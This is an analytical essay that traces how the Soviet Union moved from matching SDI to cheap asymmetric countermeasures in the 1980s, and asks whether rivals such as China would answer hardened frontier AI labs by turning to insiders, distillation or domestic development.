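# The Soviet asymmetric response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, and whether rivals would answer hardened AI labs in the same way

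## What were SDI and the hardening of AI labs meant to protect?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research programme that ran from 1983 to 1993 to develop defences, some of them in orbit, against ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union, whose missiles it was supposed to stop, first approved a large programme of its own missile defences and space weapons. It later turned to much cheaper countermeasures, which would make a shield less effective through changes to Soviet missiles and attacks on the defence itself. Historians call this second approach the asymmetric response.

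Today the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, face growing pressure to guard their work against foreign governments. Hardening a lab means securing its models, unpublished methods, staff and services against theft by well-resourced states. If a hardened lab becomes too difficult to attack, a rival has to decide what to do instead. Soviet planners faced a similar choice over SDI. China is the main case here because most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns Chinese companies.

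### Deterrence and the ABM Treaty

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were each approaching, or had reached, the point where they could destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. Neither government strikes first, because enough of the victim's missiles would survive to devastate the attacker. A defence that stopped the surviving missiles would remove the penalty for striking first, so even a weapon that only shoots down other weapons can alarm the other side.

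Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, made a version of this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in 1967. He said that missile defenses would provoke an arms race and might even provoke a first strike on the country that fielded them. Kosygin rejected this. But on 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union chose to defend Moscow, and the United States chose a field of missile silos in North Dakota. The United States closed its site in February 1976, less than a year after it became operational.

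The bargain was easier to make because a single missile could by then carry up to ten warheads, and a defender needed at least one interceptor for each. The treaty also banned mobile and space-based interceptors, so the United States could not have deployed much of what SDI later studied without breaking or leaving it.

### Reagan's shield and its layers

The declared purpose of SDI was to protect the American population. President Ronald Reagan disliked a peace that rested on the threat of mass killing, and in a televised speech on 23 March 1983 he asked American scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". In 1984 the Department of Defense set up an office to run the work.

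Planners thought in layers, because no single defence would catch everything. The flight of a long-range missile has three parts:

- In the boost phase, the first few minutes, the engines burn brightly and the missile still carries all its warheads. One hit destroys the lot, but the defender has very little time and needs weapons, or at least the mirrors or sensors that direct them, high above the launch site.
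- In midcourse the warheads coast through space for around twenty minutes. The defender has longer to shoot, and far more objects to sort through, since the attacker can release decoys alongside the warheads.
- In the terminal phase the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, which slows and burns up light decoys. Short-range interceptors then get a last, brief chance.

Layers are attractive because their effects multiply. If, for illustration, each of three layers stopped 80 per cent of the warheads that reached it, then of 1,000 warheads, 200 would get past the first layer, 40 past the second and 8 past the third. Without the first layer, which attacks missiles in their boost phase, 40 would arrive instead of 8, even if the other two coped equally well with five times as many targets, which they probably would not. An attacker looking for a weak point would therefore look hard at the boost phase,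 the first few minutes of flight.

SDI never produced a working shield of this kind. It began with lasers and particle beams, but in 1987 an American Physical Society panel reported that all such weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence. Managers turned to small orbiting interceptors. By 1991 the aim had shrunk to stopping up to two hundred missiles, and in 1993 the Clinton administration ended the programme in favour of defences against shorter-range missiles.

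### The shield as seen from Moscow

Soviet leaders did not accept that the shield was meant to protect cities, and at once accused the United States of trying to stop Soviet forces from retaliating after an American first strike. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet side largely from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee.

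The worry was that a leaky shield, though nearly useless against a full Soviet attack, would be much more useful against what survived an American first strike. Suppose the Soviet Union had 5,000 warheads and the shield stopped 90 per cent of those launched. If the Soviet Union launched them all, 500 would get through and leave the United States in ruins. If the United States struck first and destroyed 4,500 on the ground, the Soviet Union could launch only 500 in reply, and 50 would get through.

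American analysts reasoned about Soviet defences in the same way. Podvig quotes a 1983 US National Intelligence Estimate, according to which Soviet leaders would probably lack confidence in their missile defences against a large, intact American attack but would see considerable value in them against a weakened retaliation. Other American moves made the suspicion more plausible. The United States was modernising its strategic missiles, which made them better able to destroy Soviet ones, and was about to station missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory with very little warning.

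Whether Reagan intended anything of the sort hardly affected the military problem, since a planner has to prepare for what a system could do. The Soviet documents suggest, however, that in 1983 the political leadership, the military and the defence industry had not yet grasped SDI's scale or its technologies. The first objection was therefore probably to missile defence in general more than to any particular American design.

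### Weights, algorithmic secrets and access

An AI lab guards three things that a thief can copy without removing the original. A measure that protects one may do little for the other two.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024), focuses on them because they are the product of the computing, data and research that make training expensive. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. Those figures are old, but the gap between training and running costs is still the motive for theft. By 2024 at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked and could not be recovered. The weights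 of a frontier model fill terabytes and few people need to read them directly, so a laboratory can help protect them by keeping them on a small number of servers and watching for large transfers.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train and run a model well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists model designs, ways of cleaning data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. These secrets are hard to protect because they sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some fit into a few sentences. Experts at the report's workshop remarked that even the idea behind the transformer, the design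 modern language models are based on, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, along with some clues to how its makers built it. A stolen training method is useless until the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can then improve every later model.

The third thing to protect is access to the models, which the laboratories sell. A customer sends text to the company's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back, so the weights never leave. But the answers carry information about the model that produced them, and a competitor can train its own model on a large collection of them, a practice known as distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure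 Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models. Stronger server security would not prevent distillation, because it relies on the answers that the laboratories sell.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the terms the field usually uses to discuss hardening. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

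| Level | Attackers a system should stop | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
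| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The levels are based on the pooled judgement of experts rather than on measurement. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a priority operation by a top state.

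One of the report's conclusions is that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, which bears directly on a rival's choices. A laboratory could make its network almost impossible to hack and still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a compromised supplier.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, matched to the same five classes of attacker. Its upper levels would intrude much further into daily work, because staff carry the secrets in their heads. The fourth level brings strict rules on foreign travel and requires staff to report relationships. The fifth forbids remote work on protected methods and includes living quarters on site. They accept that a laboratory might reasonably hold its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second. That may be a sensible way to spend a security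 budget, but an attacker who could not steal the weights might still be able to steal the methods.

### How far the hardening has gone

Actual protection is well below the top of the scale. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, which is enough to keep out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. The rating comes from unnamed sources and covers only model weights. If it is roughly right, the fully hardened lab is still a plan, as the missile shield was when Soviet planners had to decide how to respond to it.

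Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023 that tie more capable models to stricter safeguards. RAND observed a year later that such policies had not yet set out concrete security plans, and it offered its security levels as a rough blueprint. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, proposes a first set of requirements for AI data centres that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states.

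The US government has so far relied mostly on persuasion. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and disclaims any intention to create a licensing regime. Another firm, Pillsbury, notes that the order also seeks to protect intellectual property and technology from exploitation by adversaries. Early access lets officials examine a model but does not by itself prevent theft. By October there was some doubt about whether the policy was still voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, noted that the administration had still not published the framework it was using.

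Others want the government to be directly involved. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to business judgement. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that the NSA and CISA share methods for auditing the companies' software and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop tools to rewrite it more securely.

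### Two ways to answer a rival

When one country builds a fleet of tanks, its neighbour can make a symmetric response, which answers a system with a similar one, by building tanks too. It can also make an asymmetric response by buying anti-tank missiles, which cost far less than tanks and make the fleet less useful. The Soviet Union approved programmes of both kinds in the 1980s, starting with the symmetric ones.

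These terms need care when applied to AI, because the two defences put different things at risk for the rival. SDI threatened an ability the Soviet Union already had, so Soviet countermeasures needed only to preserve that ability. A hardened laboratory withholds something the rival wants and may not have. The rival could still pursue it without breaking into the guarded servers, by recruiting an insider, distilling the model through paid access, or building its own chips and models. Switching in this way from a route that has become difficult to one that is still easy is called displacement.

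No published work appears to compare the Soviet answer to SDI with the hardening of AI laboratories. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) mentions SDI only to illustrate how new technology can make long-lived weapons obsolete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) comes closer, in a passage on fears of a first strike. It cites James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent AI's efforts, and others' view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. But it does not address whether better security would push spies towards other methods. Writers who compare the AI race with mutual assured destruction have mostly focused on sabotage, in which one state disrupts another's AI projects before they mature. An inference from SDI to theft therefore has to combine two separate records, what the Soviet Union did in the 1980s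 and what Chinese companies have done since 2025, and it holds only if the costs facing the two are alike.

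## How did the Soviet Union decide how to answer SDI?

The Soviet leadership took more than four years to settle on cheap countermeasures. In the simpler, common account, Soviet scientists saw at once that the American shield could not work, told Mikhail Gorbachev so, and turned policy towards a cheaper answer. *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (Physics Today, 2009) summarises one version, from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. According to Hoffman, the Soviet Union had plans to compete with SDI, but in 1985 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov urged Gorbachev to stop matching whatever the Americans built and to give an "asymmetrical" response.

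Velikhov may well have given that advice, but the government did not act on it that year. In July 1985 it approved two large programmes of missile defence and space weapons. People in Moscow had discussed countermeasures long before 1987, as Podvig notes, but the leadership did not approve a coordinated programme of them until the summer of that year. Anyone who uses the Soviet case to predict a rival's behaviour has to account for this delay between knowing about the cheap response and choosing it.

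### Velikhov's two studies

Velikhov, a plasma physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had first-hand knowledge of beam weapons. Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Academy's Space Research Institute, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that his friend worked on powerful lasers of interest to the military, which quickly put him in touch with the defence industry. The Potomac Institute's *Sword of Heat* quotes Velikhov as saying that he and his colleagues had managed to mount a million-watt laser.

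Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Military Industrial Commission, the government body that coordinated weapons development, asked a group of scientists, officers and industry officials chaired by Velikhov to review beam weapons. The group concluded that even prototype weapons were unlikely to be deployed before about 2000. It could draw on the Soviet experience with Terra-3, a programme that tried during the 1970s to build lasers that could destroy warheads and ended in 1978 without reaching the performance it needed. Podvig's account of the group's conclusion relies on a later interview with Nikolay Detinov, a Soviet official, and a memo of December 1986, so the reasoning behind the date is less clear than the date itself.

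The other effort was public. Velikhov chaired the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, with Sagdeev as his deputy. A group of Soviet scientists under Velikhov wrote an open letter to their American colleagues. They reminded the Americans that both countries had accepted in 1972 that attempts at defence would only feed an arms race, and asked whether they had changed their minds. The physicist Frank von Hippel, then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, recalls in Peace Magazine that he and the federation's president answered no and offered to come and talk. In November 1983 they met the committee's leaders in Moscow and Tbilisi.

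Sagdeev and the defence analyst Andrei Kokoshin chaired the committee's study of space weapons. Drafts circulated in Moscow in 1983, and a report came out in 1984. Velikhov, Sagdeev and Kokoshin published a book, *Weaponry in Space*, in 1986. Podvig thinks the secret commission had almost certainly reached very similar conclusions.

### The shield as a weapon

Soviet scientists made two arguments against SDI, which were in tension with each other. The first was that the shield would fail. FitzGerald (1987), in *Soviet Views on SDI*, describes the 1984 report as a long list of reasons why SDI was infeasible, some scientific and economic, others strategic and related to international politics. The scientists expected the system to be very costly and difficult to build, and thought an attacker could probably get round it with spinning missiles, faster-burning engines or decoys.

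The second part was that the same hardware might be useful for attack. A 1983 draft warned that a space-based system could serve directly as a first-strike weapon, and the published report had a chapter on hitting ground targets from orbit. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick 2008) argues that historians have paid too little attention to this fear. The Soviet military's term for SDI, "space-strike weapons", covered devices that could hit the ground as well as missiles in flight.

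It is physically plausible that an orbiting laser could attack targets on the ground. Westwick gives the example of a 25-megawatt laser in orbit that could deliver a kilojoule to each square centimetre of a rising missile. If all its energy arrived, it could deliver that dose to about two and a half square metres every second, and a similar dose on the ground would be far more than enough to start fires or kill people. The Sagdeev-Kokoshin group worried more about the speed of beam weapons than about burning cities. Because a beam arrives almost instantly, the group thought these weapons were especially suited to blinding an enemy's command centres and cutting its communications at the start of a war. Such attacks would also complicate deterrence, since it is hard to justify destroying New York because microwaves have burned out electronics in Moscow.

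American experts disagreed about how seriously to take this. Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, two analysts at an American think tank, calculated in 1985 that lasers strong enough for missile defence could burn down a city in minutes. In March 1986 three physicists from a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences told the State Department that lasers were a poor way to start fires and would not work against missile silos. They thought aircraft, submarines in port and people's eyesight were more likely targets. Overall, they judged that space-strike weapons were feasible but much less effective than the nuclear weapons both countries already had.

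In June 1985 Gorbachev, who had been general secretary for about three months, wrote to Reagan asking what difference it made whether ballistic missiles or lasers carried out a disarming first strike, except that lasers would do it almost instantly. This fear that SDI could be used to attack was half of the scientists' argument, but it was little help to anyone opposing a Soviet space programme. The Soviet Union could ignore a shield that would not work, or defeat it cheaply, but a new class of offensive weapon gave it a reason to want the same. Westwick finds the fear strongest in the institutions that had hardware to sell, and quotes a Soviet laser scientist complaining about the "hotheads" at the missile ministry's analysis institute.

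### Why Moscow approved a matching programme

For more than a year after Reagan's speech, SDI hardly figured in Soviet weapons planning. The Military Industrial Commission scheduled about twenty meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none of them on anything that Podvig could link to the American initiative. That August the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but both steps continued earlier diplomacy. On 27 November 1984 the government approved Kontakt, an air-launched anti-satellite rocket, in response to a similar American weapon that was not part of SDI. The US Air Force had tested that weapon for the second time two weeks earlier. Kontakt's promoters used the old argument that the Soviet Union had to have whatever the United States had.

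The Soviet defence industry was more enthusiastic about SDI than the politicians or the generals were. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, examined the Soviet response decades later. His *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* quotes M. I. Gerasev, of Moscow's Institute for the USA and Canada, on zealots who "came running with comprehensive projects expecting to be showered with funds". The keenest lobby was the Ministry of General Machine Building, which ran the country's missile and space industry. One of its design bureaus, Energia, had already drawn up plans for orbital battle stations, including one meant to strike targets on the ground.

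On 15 July 1985 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved the industry's proposals. The declared aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a layered missile defence on the ground and in space. Nobody committed the state to deploying one. The work came in two packages:

- D-20 covered defences on the ground. At its centre was A-135, a new missile defence for Moscow, with two successors on the drawing board. It also included a mobile system for especially important sites, a short-range defence for missile silos that would apparently have used metal rods to destroy incoming warheads, and research on computers, decoys and ground-based beam weapons.
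- SK-1000 covered space. It included research on beam weapons to hit missiles in their boost phase, space mines, orbiting and ground-launched anti-satellite interceptors, and a laser called Skif. It also included studies of space-strike weapons, the very thing Gorbachev had complained of to Reagan a few weeks before.

Much of this work predated SDI. The government had first approved the Moscow system in 1978, and Skif dated from 1976. SK-1000 also included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite then in development, even the Mir space station and navigation satellites, which had nothing to do with stopping missiles. Podvig thinks the industry probably bundled these projects with the anti-SDI work to make their funding more secure. The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) also notes that many Soviet programmes were already running when Reagan announced SDI. The July decision therefore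 started less new work than its size on paper suggests, and Podvig doubts that it put measurable strain on the Soviet economy.

Several things helped the industry get its way. Officials in Washington were openly debating whether to stop observing SALT II, the 1979 agreement that limited long-range missiles and bombers, and to many in Moscow arms control as a whole seemed to be collapsing. Gorbachev was new, and Westwick describes him as trying to appease the national-security apparatus until early 1986. Some political and military leaders worried that missile defences would make war more likely, but they had no worked-out alternative to the programme. The first summit between Gorbachev and Reagan was still four months away.

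Podvig's earlier Russian dissertation, *Противоракетная оборона как фактор стратегических взаимоотношений СССР/России и США в 1945-2003 гг* (2004), describes a procedure for choosing weapons that favoured the people who built them. The ministries and the armed forces decided on new weapons between them, and the armed forces did not control the development money. Once a project reached full development, it usually went on to serial production, even when the military objected. The foreign ministry had almost no say, and diplomats often did not know the technical details of the weapons they were negotiating about. An interdepartmental group coordinated positions for arms talks, but usually only after the leadership had made the decision in principle. Anyone who thought a system might upset the strategic balance had no obvious way to warn the people who could have acted on it.

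### The public denial

In December 1985, five months after the July decision, Velikhov and Sagdeev appeared before reporters in Moscow alongside a deputy chief of the general staff. Asked whether the Soviet Union would match SDI, Velikhov replied that it was "not getting involved in any adventures" of that kind. He added that Soviet scientists were developing responses twice as cost-effective, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*. His description of Soviet policy was false, though Podvig does not say how much he knew about D-20 and SK-1000. Statements like his probably helped create the impression that Moscow had chosen cheap counters from the start.

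American officials did not believe the denials. At a roundtable in November 1986, published in the Heritage Foundation's *The "Red Shield"* (1986), Frank Gaffney of the Pentagon charged that the Soviet Union was trying to stop only the American programme while relentlessly pursuing its own. He estimated that strategic defence had taken half of Soviet spending on strategic forces over several decades. James McCrery of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that the Soviet Union was putting several times as much effort as the United States into exotic weapons such as lasers and particle beams. FitzGerald found almost no mention of Soviet military work in space in publications written for Soviet readers, and most of what she found was denial. Although relations had improved by the end of the decade, Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, was still calling on Moscow to admit to work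 that had begun long before 1983.

The Americans were right that the Soviet Union had a programme, which the government had approved at the highest level and Soviet spokesmen denied. But the Americans exaggerated its size and maturity. Gaffney's figure of half of strategic spending covered defences of every sort, and McCrery's survey included bunkers, shelters and thousands of ordinary anti-aircraft missiles. McCrery also conceded that Soviet spending was very difficult to convert into dollars. Most of the D-20 and SK-1000 projects never got beyond paper. In 1989 Velikhov took a group of Americans to Sary Shagan, a test site in Kazakhstan, to see an anti-satellite laser that had alarmed the Pentagon. Thomas Cochran, one of the visitors, recalls in Peace Magazine that it was far less capable than the Pentagon had claimed.

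McCrery and the roundtable's moderator both cited the large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which was stronger evidence. Its location violated the ABM Treaty, as the Soviet Union accepted in September 1989 when it agreed to dismantle the radar. But Cochran and von Hippel, who went inside with a congressional delegation in 1987, concluded that it had nothing to do with directing a missile defence.

### From showpiece to embarrassment

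Between 1985 and 1987, the Soviet leadership went from treating Skif, a planned orbital laser for disabling satellites, as a top priority to seeing it as a diplomatic liability. After eight years the project had produced no hardware, because nobody had a laser fit for space. In August 1984 the missile ministry therefore ordered a demonstration craft, Skif-D, which would carry a laser borrowed from an aircraft programme. Podvig finds no direct evidence that SDI prompted the order. A likelier reason is that Energiya, a new rocket able to carry very large payloads, was nearing its first flight.

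The July 1985 decisions brought the flight forward to 1986. Since no working weapon could be ready by then, the engineers were to build a mock-up, Skif-DM, also known as Polyus. It was 37 metres long, weighed about 80 tonnes, and had to be mounted on the side of the rocket. The industry wanted to put the mock-up in orbit to prove that it could build complex military systems in space, which would justify the rest of the matching programme.

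While the launch was delayed, engineers added real equipment to the mock-up: a radar and a low-power laser for aiming, targets that the craft would release and track, and a system for venting a laser's exhaust gas without pushing the craft off course. The mock-up was largely complete by the autumn of 1986.

At Reykjavik in October, Gorbachev and Reagan came close to agreeing on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Gorbachev's demand that the United States keep its SDI work inside the laboratory for ten years. Testing a Soviet laser battle station in orbit would have contradicted that demand, and in February 1987 the state commission in charge of the flight cancelled the target and tracking experiments and a simulated firing of the laser.

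Gorbachev visited the launch site at Baikonur in May. According to Yonas, he announced on arrival that there would be no launch, but relented after Oleg Baklanov, the space industry's leader, and his engineers spent the evening briefing him on the rocket's achievements. Podvig says only that the Politburo approved the launch at the last moment. Energiya lifted off on 15 May 1987 and performed well. Skif-DM then separated, but a guidance fault left it pointing the wrong way when it fired its engines, and it fell into the Pacific.

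Yonas suspects that Gorbachev had this launch in mind at Reykjavik, and that he insisted on confining SDI testing to the laboratory in the hope of restraining his own defence industry as well as Reagan. Yonas admits this is a guess, and the launch was still seven months away. Podvig has better evidence for a related conclusion, that Soviet political leaders could not resist the industry's pressure to keep up with the Americans and doubted they could control where it would lead. An American promise to hold back would have removed the industry's best argument. By September 1987 all work on the next Skif craft had stopped without a formal order. Soviet projects that lost their patrons usually ran out of money instead of being formally cancelled.

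### The turn after Reykjavik

The Politburo met on 14 October 1986, two days after the summit ended. According to the working notes in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), on 13 October members had received the records of the talks with Reagan, and at the meeting they had a draft resolution before them. Podvig reports that the Politburo asked the Ministry of Defence that day what the country's nuclear forces should look like if the two sides agreed on reductions. It also asked the military and industry for proposals to speed up work on countermeasures to an American shield, particularly its space-based part.

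The two requests were connected because a leaky defense works better against a smaller force, so deep cuts would make SDI more of a worry. The Soviet government wanted reductions but could not get Reagan to give up SDI in exchange, so it needed some assurance that its remaining missiles would still get through. Military planners were working on this problem by January 1987. A memo from that month compares four scenarios, and in the worst, the two countries cut their forces by half and the United States then withdraws from every treaty.

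The answers went to the Defence Council in July 1987 and became two programmes. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") was to make Soviet missiles better at getting through a shield, and the government approved it on 8 August. Kontseptsiya-R, which was aimed at the shield's satellites, was approved at about the same time.

| Programme | Approved | Ministry in charge | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
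| D-20 | July 1985 | Radio Industry | Missile defence from the ground |
| SK-1000 | July 1985 | General Machine Building | Missile defence and other weapons in space |
| Protivodeystviye | August 1987 | General Machine Building | Missiles that can penetrate a shield |
| Kontseptsiya-R | Summer 1987 | Radio Industry | Attacks on the shield's satellites |

The same two ministries ran both responses. Gorbachev could change course without defeating the defence industry because the new programmes gave it other work, much of it already under way. Some of the core projects dated from 1984 or earlier. Protivodeystviye grew out of an existing effort to modernise the missile force, and Kontseptsiya-R absorbed Kontakt, the air-launched rocket of 1984. Most of the measures needed no technical breakthrough and were relatively cheap.

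Meanwhile, the technical case for the matching programme was weakening. The performance requirements that the military had drawn up for missile defences as part of D-20 proved unrealistic, and estimates made in 1987 gave the Moscow system a much smaller role than its backers had promised in 1985. The system was meant partly to intercept up to 35 of the American Pershing II missiles stationed in Europe. Early in 1987, soon after the physicist Andrei Sakharov publicly urged a similar separation, Gorbachev separated the question of those missiles from SDI, and a treaty to scrap them was soon close. Work on the Moscow defence continued, but more slowly.

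None of the Protivodeystviye measures went into service under the programme. They were contingency plans, for use if the talks on reductions failed or if the United States left the ABM Treaty. The planners could wait, because any new features would have to go into the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s.

Soviet public statements lagged behind the decisions. In December 1986, two months after the Politburo's request, a panel of leading Soviet researchers published what the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called the first detailed statement of possible Soviet responses. The panel estimated that overcoming the shield would cost "a fraction" of the billions needed for SDI. The policy was already several months old by around the end of 1987, when Podvig's dissertation says Soviet officials began regularly using the phrase "asymmetric response".

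### How much did the scientists matter?

Velikhov advised a succession of Soviet leaders and, according to Yonas, went to every one of Gorbachev's meetings with Reagan. In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the broadest case for the influence of people like Velikhov. He follows networks of scientists, physicians and peace campaigners across the Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev years and finds that their work made a real difference to arms control on the Soviet side. Physics Today's review of the book called this a powerful argument, and noted that officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. Von Hippel similarly recalls that Reagan's speech reopened the seemingly settled question of whether offence would beat defence. By his account, it took discussions in both capitals to re-establish that it would, and Velikhov and Sagdeev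 made the case inside the Central Committee.

Podvig gives the scientists much less credit for the decision of 1985. The defence industry won approval for its programme even though Velikhov's commission had reached a sceptical verdict and the military had carried out its own studies. Some of the sceptical reports may have helped the industry, because they recommended more research on beam weapons, and research was most of what it was asking for. Yonas quotes briefing papers in which officials told Gorbachev that the United States was four or five years ahead on space-based defence, and that American planners wanted to let through no more than one missile in a thousand. Velikhov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet negotiators and military experts had expected American weapons in space by 1990. Yonas concludes that scientific advice was credible to other scientists but irrelevant to the people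 making the decisions.

That is probably too strong. In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his advisers whether "we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI", which suggests that some of the scepticism had reached him. Podvig himself writes in the dissertation that contacts between Soviet and American scientists played a very noticeable role in shaping how people in Moscow thought about strategic weapons, and that civilian experts took a growing part in policy from the mid-1980s.

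The disagreement is smaller when diplomacy and weapons-building are considered separately. Podvig, citing Evangelista, accepts that scientists contributed to the 1983 halt to anti-satellite tests. The weapon's designers were not told of the halt in advance. Scientists had access to the general secretary and the diplomats, who decided what the Soviet Union would offer or stop testing, but they had little influence over the ministries, which decided what it would build. Reykjavik linked diplomacy to weapons-building, because leaders who wanted an agreement now had to consider how their own space programme affected it. The Hoover Institution's study of the Soviet preparations finds that Gorbachev and his aide Anatoly Chernyaev were by then willing and able to override important institutional interests in setting the negotiating position.

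Even in 1987, the military and the defence industry drew up the detailed plans. Velikhov's circle had helped by giving the leadership reasons to believe that such plans would work, but its contribution was smaller than is commonly claimed.

The most favourable testimony comes from friends reminiscing shortly after Velikhov's death. One of their stories shows how unreliable a personal channel to Gorbachev could be. In 1987 a colleague told Velikhov that the Soviet Union could detect nuclear warheads aboard ships from miles away. Sagdeev wanted to work out first whether the signal would stand out from the background, but Velikhov had already told Gorbachev, and the bureaucracy ordered a large national programme to demonstrate the method. Several senior weapons scientists signed a letter to Gorbachev explaining that it could not work. According to Sagdeev, red tape helped keep the letter from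 reaching Gorbachev.

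## How would the cheap countermeasures have worked, and what would they have cost?

The Soviet countermeasures of 1987 were split into two programmes, Protivodeystviye for the missiles and Kontseptsiya-R for attacks on the shield's satellites. Soviet spokesmen had long said such measures would be cheap, and by then American officials had a test for whether a low cost mattered.

### Nitze's test

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender must spend to cancel one more unit of the attacker's effort, divided by what that unit costs the attacker. Suppose an attacker adds a missile for $50 million and the defender needs $200 million of extra lasers and interceptors to stop it. The ratio is 4, and a defender with a similar budget will be unable to keep up. If the extra defences cost only $25 million, the ratio is 0.5 and the attacker is wasting money. Because the ratio covers only the next missile,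 a shield could cost far more in total than the missiles it faces and still have a ratio below 1, provided that most of its cost were fixed and extending it were cheap.

Paul Nitze, the Reagan administration's most experienced arms-control adviser, set two requirements for deploying a missile shield, Time reported. He did so in an address in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 (listed in the State Department's *Editorial Note* as "On the Road to a More Stable Peace"). The shield had to be "survivable", because one that an enemy could knock out would be a tempting target for a first strike. It also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", so that adding defences was cheaper than adding offensive weapons. If the technology failed these standards, he said, "we are not about to deploy them". The requirements became known as the Nitze Criteria, and according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*,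 he was still citing them after Reagan left office.

Attacks on satellites would make a shield fail the first requirement, and better missiles would make it fail the second. Later in 1985, Congress's technical advisers wrote that each side would have a strong incentive to add offensive weapons unless it was convinced that it could not afford to counter the other's defences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*.

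### Less time to shoot

The most obvious change to the missiles was to make their engines burn faster, which would shorten the boost phase. In the early 1980s the heaviest Soviet missiles, the liquid-fuelled R-36M family (SS-18 in the West), burned for about five minutes, while the solid-fuelled American MX burned for about three.

If missiles burn for less time, the defender needs many more satellites to intercept them. The following figures are illustrative, not Soviet or American estimates. Suppose the shield consists of satellites carrying small rockets, and the first rocket leaves its satellite 40 seconds after a Soviet launch. The rocket has 140 seconds to reach a missile that burns for 180 seconds, but only 60 seconds to reach one that burns for 100. If the rocket flies at constant speed, its range is proportional to the time available, and the area within range is proportional to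 the square of that time. Since (60/140)² is about 0.18, each satellite covers only 18 per cent of the former area. The defender then needs about 5.4 times as many satellites to keep the same number within reach of the launch site.

| Burn time of the missile | Flight time left for the interceptor | Area each satellite covers | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 260 seconds | 345% | 0.3 times as many |
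| 180 seconds | 140 seconds | 100% | Baseline |
| 100 seconds | 60 seconds | 18% | 5.4 times as many |
| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 2% | 49 times as many |

The calculation assumes the satellites are evenly spread and ignores the Earth's curvature, the missile's height and the time a rocket needs to accelerate. Allowing for acceleration would make the penalty larger, because the seconds lost are those in which the rocket would be flying fastest.

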